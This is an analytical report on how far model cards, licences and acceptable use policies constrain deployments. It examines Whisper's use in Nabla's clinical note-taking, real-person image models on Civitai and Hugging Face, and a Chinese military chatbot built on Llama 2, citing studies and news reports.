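Developers may struggle to enforce behavioural-use licences because copyright may not protect a model's weights. These licences permit people to copy a protected work on certain conditions. If the weights aren't protected, people may not need that permission, and the conditions would be much weaker. Chae and colleagues consider weights less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, but no court has settled the question.

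A contract is an alternative, and it helps to make users accept the terms before they can get the model, as StarCoder does. Gorwa and Veale explain that terms people actively accept are generally stronger in court than terms that are only posted on a site. But someone who accepts the terms may pass the model on to others who haven't agreed to anything. Klyman cites an argument that people who receive a model under a responsible AI licence have no duty to enforce its restrictions against later recipients, and that the original developer can't sue them either.

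Developers also have to detect violations, which is hard once a model runs on someone else's computer. In April 2024, Klyman studied the acceptable use policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. Those 12 nonetheless prohibited more uses on average (24.5) than the developers that kept their models closed (20). One possible explanation, according to Klyman, is that a long list has little downside for a developer that can't enforce it against individuals anyway.

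Policies can work without enforcement, though. Klyman expects companies to follow them mostly because of the legal risk, and points out that most users have no interest in generating prohibited content. The missing labels therefore matter more, because even a cautious company can only follow terms it knows about.

The terms may also not make sense for the new application. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery that present a risk of death or injury, but did not define "heavy machinery". Klyman suggests that Meta could plausibly accuse a robotics company of a violation for using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. When someone merges two models with different policies, it is unclear how to combine the lists of restrictions. Preserving every restriction word for word could therefore block useful work or leave developers with rules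 that nobody can apply.

Hugging Face can enforce licences more directly than most model developers because it can remove models from its site. Its content policy covers material that violates an applicable licence. Gorwa and Veale describe a 2023 case involving a model that apparently let users produce audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. The uploader had built it with a voice-conversion project whose licence prohibits "religious and political activities". Hugging Face's staff cited that clause when they took the model down, so the upstream project's restriction was enforced against a model built with it.

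The case raises doubts about enforcement. Hugging Face at first redacted the takedown request and later said that the rights holder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure lay behind the request, and they note that the model's output would count as legitimate satire in many countries. By contrast, when Chinese authorities cited Chinese law in asking GitHub to remove similar software in 2021, GitHub apparently left much of it available in Europe. Hugging Face lets developers write their own licences, so its staff may have to decide what counts as "political" under terms they did not draft. Removing a model from the site also does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

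EU law now gives some statements of intended use a legal role, but mainly as information. The AI Act usually exempts general-purpose models with a free and open-source licence from its documentation duties. According to Chae and colleagues, developers must publish a model's weights and information about its architecture and usage to qualify, and a model card can often supply this information. Developers might therefore need to describe a model's use whether or not it is exempt. But the Act doesn't require developers to enforce their acceptable use policies or to prohibit particular uses, as Klyman notes, so these documentation rules don't turn a card's out-of-scope list into a ban.

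## Deployments outside the uses that the model card declared

In at least three well-documented cases, people have used or adapted a model for a purpose that its developers had advised against or forbidden. A company built a medical note-taking tool on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, uploaders shared thousands of models for generating images of real people, and researchers linked to the Chinese military built a chatbot on Meta's Llama. These cases show that declared limits don't always prevent a use, but they don't show how often the limits fail. No published study seems to have compared a representative sample of applications with what the models' cards allow.

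### OpenAI's warning about Whisper

In July 2024, OpenAI's model card for *Whisper* large-v3 listed AI researchers as the primary intended users in a section headed "Evaluated Use". OpenAI also thought the model could be useful to developers who need speech recognition, especially in English, so building a product on it was not in itself out of scope.

OpenAI didn't mention medicine, but two of its recommendations for Whisper matter there. It said users should evaluate the model "in a particular context and domain" before deploying it, and advised against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccurate output could have serious consequences. It also acknowledged that Whisper sometimes hallucinates, producing text nobody spoke, and that it couldn't restrict a released model to the intended uses. The card's licence, Apache 2.0, contains no such restriction.

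Customers who run Whisper on OpenAI's servers have stricter terms. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Fox reports that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI's usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes decision-making uses there, while the card for the downloadable model only recommends against use in high-risk domains. A hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own computers could therefore go against this advice without breaking a rule.

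Distributors can also weaken the advice when they pass it on to customers. In its cloud catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, Microsoft recommends using the model "with caution in high-risk domains". A hospital that read only this sentence wouldn't learn that OpenAI had advised against using the model in such domains at all.

### How often Whisper invents text

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem on 13,140 recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a control group. The recordings were about a sentence long and lasted 10 seconds on average.

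The researchers ran the recordings through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023. Since invented text tends to change from one run to the next, they looked for recordings where the two results differed and Whisper had produced more words than the speaker. They checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings (1.4%). The true number is probably higher, because this method misses text that Whisper invents identically both times.

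About 38% of the transcripts with hallucinations contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence or made-up illnesses. The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses may explain part of the gap, since recordings from people with aphasia had no detectable speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group. A tool that performs well on average could therefore do worse for stroke patients.

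OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that December, only 12 still produced hallucinations. They also tested a random sample of 250 recordings and found one new case.

The downloadable Whisper model still hallucinates. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that large-v3 hallucinated on 86.88% of recordings that contained no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40.3% for the same version, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of recordings. Neither figure is an error rate for medical appointments, which consist mostly of speech.

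Other models may inherit the problem. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers train new speech recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's output. However, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

### Whisper in medical notes

In *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool made by Nabla to transcribe and summarise conversations with patients. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled 7 million visits. The company said it had fine-tuned the model on medical language, knew about its hallucinations and was working to reduce them.

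Burke and Schellmann do not describe any patient who was harmed, and they give no error rate for Nabla's tool. Their most striking medical example, an invented drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics", comes from the researchers' recordings, not a patient's notes. They also quote engineers who found hallucinations in half or nearly all of their own Whisper transcripts, but these accounts are hard to interpret without knowing what the recordings were like. The news report and "Careless Whisper" are not fully independent, because Hilke Schellmann co-wrote both.

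One criticism in the report applies only to Nabla, whose tool erased the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that nobody can catch errors without the recording.

Two Nabla employees, Raison and Humeau, replied soon afterwards in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. They wrote that the company had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, which it based on Whisper and trained on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Software turns the transcript into a note, splits the note into single facts, and uses a language model to check each fact against the transcript and what is known about the patient. The clinician who saw the patient then reviews the note before it goes into the patient's record.

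Raison and Humeau also defended Nabla's audio policy. Clinicians could choose to store a visit's recording if their employer and the patient agreed, but Nabla thought that storing every recording by default would create more privacy problems than it solved. They said that over 45,000 clinicians used the tool, that it had covered 9 million visits in two years, and that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

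### Whether testing can satisfy the card

Nabla in effect argues that it did what OpenAI asked by adapting the model to medicine and testing it there. One could object that OpenAI's advice against use in high-risk domains has no exception for companies that test first, so a hospital would remain a high-risk setting however good the test results were.

The defence seems sound in principle, though. OpenAI gave the advice because inaccurate output can lead to bad outcomes, and that reason no longer applies if a company makes errors rare enough or catches them in time. OpenAI also wrote the card about its own weights, and Nabla's model has different ones. Modifying Whisper can help. *Calm-Whisper* presents a version that hallucinates over 80% less on recordings without speech and transcribes speech as accurately as before.

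It is harder to tell whether Nabla has made errors rare enough. *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (Nabla, 2024) reported that the company's model produced no hallucinations on the 187 recordings from "Careless Whisper". Reviewers compared the output with the correct transcripts in three separate passes. But Koenecke and colleagues had singled out those recordings because Whisper failed on them, and they found no comparable hallucinations when they tried the same recordings on speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. Nabla's model could therefore avoid Whisper's mistakes on these recordings and still make its own on others.

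The recordings also differ from medical appointments because they are single sentences from interviews in which people retell fairy tales or describe pictures. In 2026, Nabla's post still said the company was working to publish the test's code.

The sample is too small as well. Even if the 187 recordings had been a random sample, finding no errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6% (by a common rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of recordings). A 15-minute appointment contains ninety 10-second stretches. At the 1.4% rate of Whisper in early 2023, and if errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one hallucination would be

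1 − (1 − 0.014)^90 ≈ 72%

To keep that chance below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 9,000. Real errors probably cluster, and many would be harmless, but a test on 187 recordings can't distinguish a tool that reliable from one that invents something in most appointments.

Nabla has also tested its speech recognition on medical vocabulary, which is closer to what OpenAI asked for. *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* describes versions of Whisper that Nabla fine-tuned on 740 hours of English and 586 hours of French. In what appears to be the English test, the version trained on both languages had an error rate of 19.6% on medical terms, compared with 21.9% for Microsoft's Azure and 22.6% for the version trained only on English. Nabla later used far more data, so its current model is probably better.

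These results are useful for choosing a transcription engine, but they don't measure hallucination. A hallucinated sentence about a drug that was never prescribed adds only a few words to the error count, and Koenecke and colleagues warn that average error rates can hide this kind of mistake. Nabla's other safeguards have gaps too.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
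| Automatic fact check | The transcript and patient information | Much of what the speech recogniser invents, because it is already in the transcript |
| Clinician's review | The clinician's memory of the visit | Plausible details that the clinician has forgotten or skims over |
| User feedback | Clinicians who notice and report errors | Errors that nobody notices |
| Stored audio | Permission for each recording | Errors in all other visits |

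The clinician's review is probably the best protection, since the clinician was in the room. Nabla also says that professional medical scribes evaluate each new version, but it gave no results in its reply. In a convincing test, outside reviewers would compare the final notes with the audio for a random sample of appointments, with the patients' consent, and report the results separately for patients whose speech has long pauses. Nabla did some of the evaluation OpenAI recommended, but without such a test we don't know whether its tool is safe enough to set aside the advice about high-risk domains.

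The controversy does not seem to have driven Nabla out of the market, and the company has since announced a $70 million funding round. There is still no public measurement of the rate of harm to patients.

### Image models that depict real people

Developers of image generators were more explicit about impersonation than OpenAI was about medicine. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers an early version of the image generator, lists "Impersonating individuals without their consent" as misuse. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, a page for a more widely used version, includes the same item. The developers took the list of misuses from the card of another image generator, DALL-E Mini, and stated that it applied equally to their model.

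The copied list's item on sexual content covers the consent of people who might see an image, but not that of the person shown in it. The impersonation item therefore gives people the clearest protection against appearing in sexual images.

In October 2024, Black Forest Labs' model card for *FLUX.1 dev* prohibited using the model or its derivatives for non-consensual nudity or harassment, but it did not prohibit all realistic pictures of real people.

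In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models made to depict identifiable people. They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. There were 34,439 by December 2024, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

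The tag doesn't show which base model someone used, so the researchers also examined 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They left out models with few downloads and judged the rest by their names and descriptions.

| Model family | Models examined | Models of real people | Of these, also labelled sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 127 |
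| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 130 |

About 96% of the models of real people depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues found no reference to the depicted person's consent in any of the cards they examined.

The 810 Stable Diffusion models appear to conflict with the ban on impersonation, but only if the cards of their base versions included that ban. Stable Diffusion is a family of models, and the researchers didn't match each variant with the card of its base. A Flux variant that produces ordinary portraits of an actor doesn't clearly break Flux's terms until someone uses it for harassment or nudity. The 130 models labelled sexual are the most likely violations, but those labels rest on indirect signs, such as the depicted woman's work in adult films.

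The study can't show how much harm these models caused. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and a download could lead to thousands of images or none. They cite a survey in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake, which is evidence of a serious problem but doesn't connect the images to particular models.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to payment processors and new legislation, not to anything in the base models' cards. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, and users moved over 5,000 to Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some remained there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

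Many of the re-uploaded models had generic names and pages that did not reveal whom the models depicted. A researcher who judged models by name and description, as Hawkins and colleagues did, would have missed them. After a ban, the number of visible violations can therefore fall much faster than the number of models in circulation.

This makes newer counts hard to compare with older ones. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites and found 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for harmful services, in data up to May 2026. Only 935 of these were for depicting real people, compared with the 34,439 on Civitai alone in 2024. The ban probably explains part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues also used a keyword search and counted only models openly advertised for that purpose. They defined harmful services by the sites' policies, not the base models'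 cards, so their total doesn't measure departures from declared use.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had described a military chatbot, ChatBIT, in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, according to the report as reprinted in the Ghanaian Times (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The researchers hoped people could use the chatbot for intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions (GZERO Media, *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*).

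Reuters identified ChatBIT's base model as Llama 2 13B. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* for Llama 2 lists as out of scope any use that the company's acceptable use policy or licence prohibits, and the policy banned military uses and espionage. The card also lists use in languages other than English as out of scope. ChatBIT probably works in Chinese, and if so, it was outside the declared uses for both reasons.

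The researchers could in principle make Llama 2 work well in Chinese and show this with tests, much as Nabla claims to have done for medicine. But no test result could make a military use acceptable under Meta's policy, because Meta excluded the purpose itself.

It is slightly uncertain which card applied, because The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls the base model "Llama-13B", which could mean the first generation of Llama. In a copy of that generation's card on Hugging Face, Meta describes a model for research and warns against building applications on it "without further risk evaluation and mitigation". The researchers could at least have argued that they met this condition, which they could not have done under Llama 2's card.

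Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", according to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*. Meta also described the base model as outdated. Reuters wrote only of potential military applications. The case therefore shows that researchers built a model for a forbidden purpose, but it doesn't establish that soldiers used the model or that it caused harm.

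Llama 2's ban on military use was about as strong as a developer can make it. Klyman points out that a model card is not an enforceable contract, so uses it lists as out of scope don't have the same status as uses that a policy prohibits. Llama 2's card referred to a policy that was part of the licence, so both documents covered military use, but the ban still depended on people's willingness to comply.

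Meta then changed its policy. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* describes an update to the rule on military use, and TechRadar reports that Meta is letting the US military use Llama. A use that is forbidden one month can therefore be allowed for some users the next, even if the model hasn't changed. Anyone checking an application against the declared uses has to find the wording that applied at the time.

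### Deployers who changed course

If a deployer abandoned a plan after reading a model card, that would be good evidence that the card worked. None of the studies and reports discussed here describes this happening, though a few cases come close.

Raison and Humeau gave Whisper's "well-documented limitations" as the reason Nabla invested in its own model. A company might respond this way to a good limitations section, but they didn't mention Whisper's model card, and Nabla's engineers could have discovered the same problems by using Whisper.

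Hugging Face also acted on an upstream restriction when it removed the Xi Jinping singing model, but that restriction was in a licence rather than a model card. The company applied it unevenly: 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that models doing essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed online.

The lack of clear examples isn't strong evidence that cards have no effect. A clinic that reads OpenAI's warning and keeps its human typists has no reason to announce the decision, and reporters have little reason to cover it.

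### Why the cases give no rate

Researchers can't calculate how often people depart from declared uses because they don't know the number of departures or the total number of deployments. The departures in these cases became public because a company advertised its customers, uploaders tagged their models, and researchers published a paper.

Known cases can overstate how often organisations deploy a model outside its declared uses. Suppose organisations have deployed a model 10,000 times, including 100 times (1%) outside its declared uses. If reporters hear about one in ten of those 100 deployments and one in 1,000 of the rest, they will know of about ten of each. About half the known cases would then be outside the declared uses, even though the true rate is 1%.

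Known cases could also understate the problem, because people who disregard a warning may be more likely to keep quiet about it. A hospital might run Whisper on its own servers without telling anyone, and a company might not know which speech recogniser its supplier uses. Developers could provide some of the missing information for models they host themselves, but Klyman found that they rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

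Download counts don't give the total either. Burke and Schellmann report that one version of Whisper was downloaded over 4.2 million times in a month. But an organisation may download a model many times, or use a single download to serve thousands of clinicians.

The larger studies measure only related things. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, the 2025 version of work by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues on risk sections, counted how many applications on Hugging Face used each model, as a sign of its popularity, but didn't examine what the applications were for. It also found that, among 789 models on a leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. People who choose a model by its score may therefore have fewer warnings to follow.

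Wang and colleagues looked more directly at applications, finding 1,102 GitHub projects that used the harmful image models in their study. The projects range from research tools to sexual chatbots, so an application isn't necessarily harmful just because it uses a model designed for harm. Because the researchers started with harmful models, they couldn't estimate how often people misuse ordinary ones. The licence studies cover many ordinary applications but compare only the labels.

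Researchers could estimate how often public applications use models in ways their cards exclude. They would select models whose cards contain a clear exclusion, such as a ban on production use, and randomly sample the Hugging Face and GitHub applications that load them. At least two people would then read each application's description and code and judge whether it falls within the exclusion, or answer "can't tell". A large share of "can't tell" answers would mean that either the cards or the applications are too vague to compare.

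Studying private deployments would require a different method, such as a confidential survey of a random sample of hospitals or employers. Researchers would also have to question the software suppliers, since a hospital that buys a finished product may never have seen the model card.
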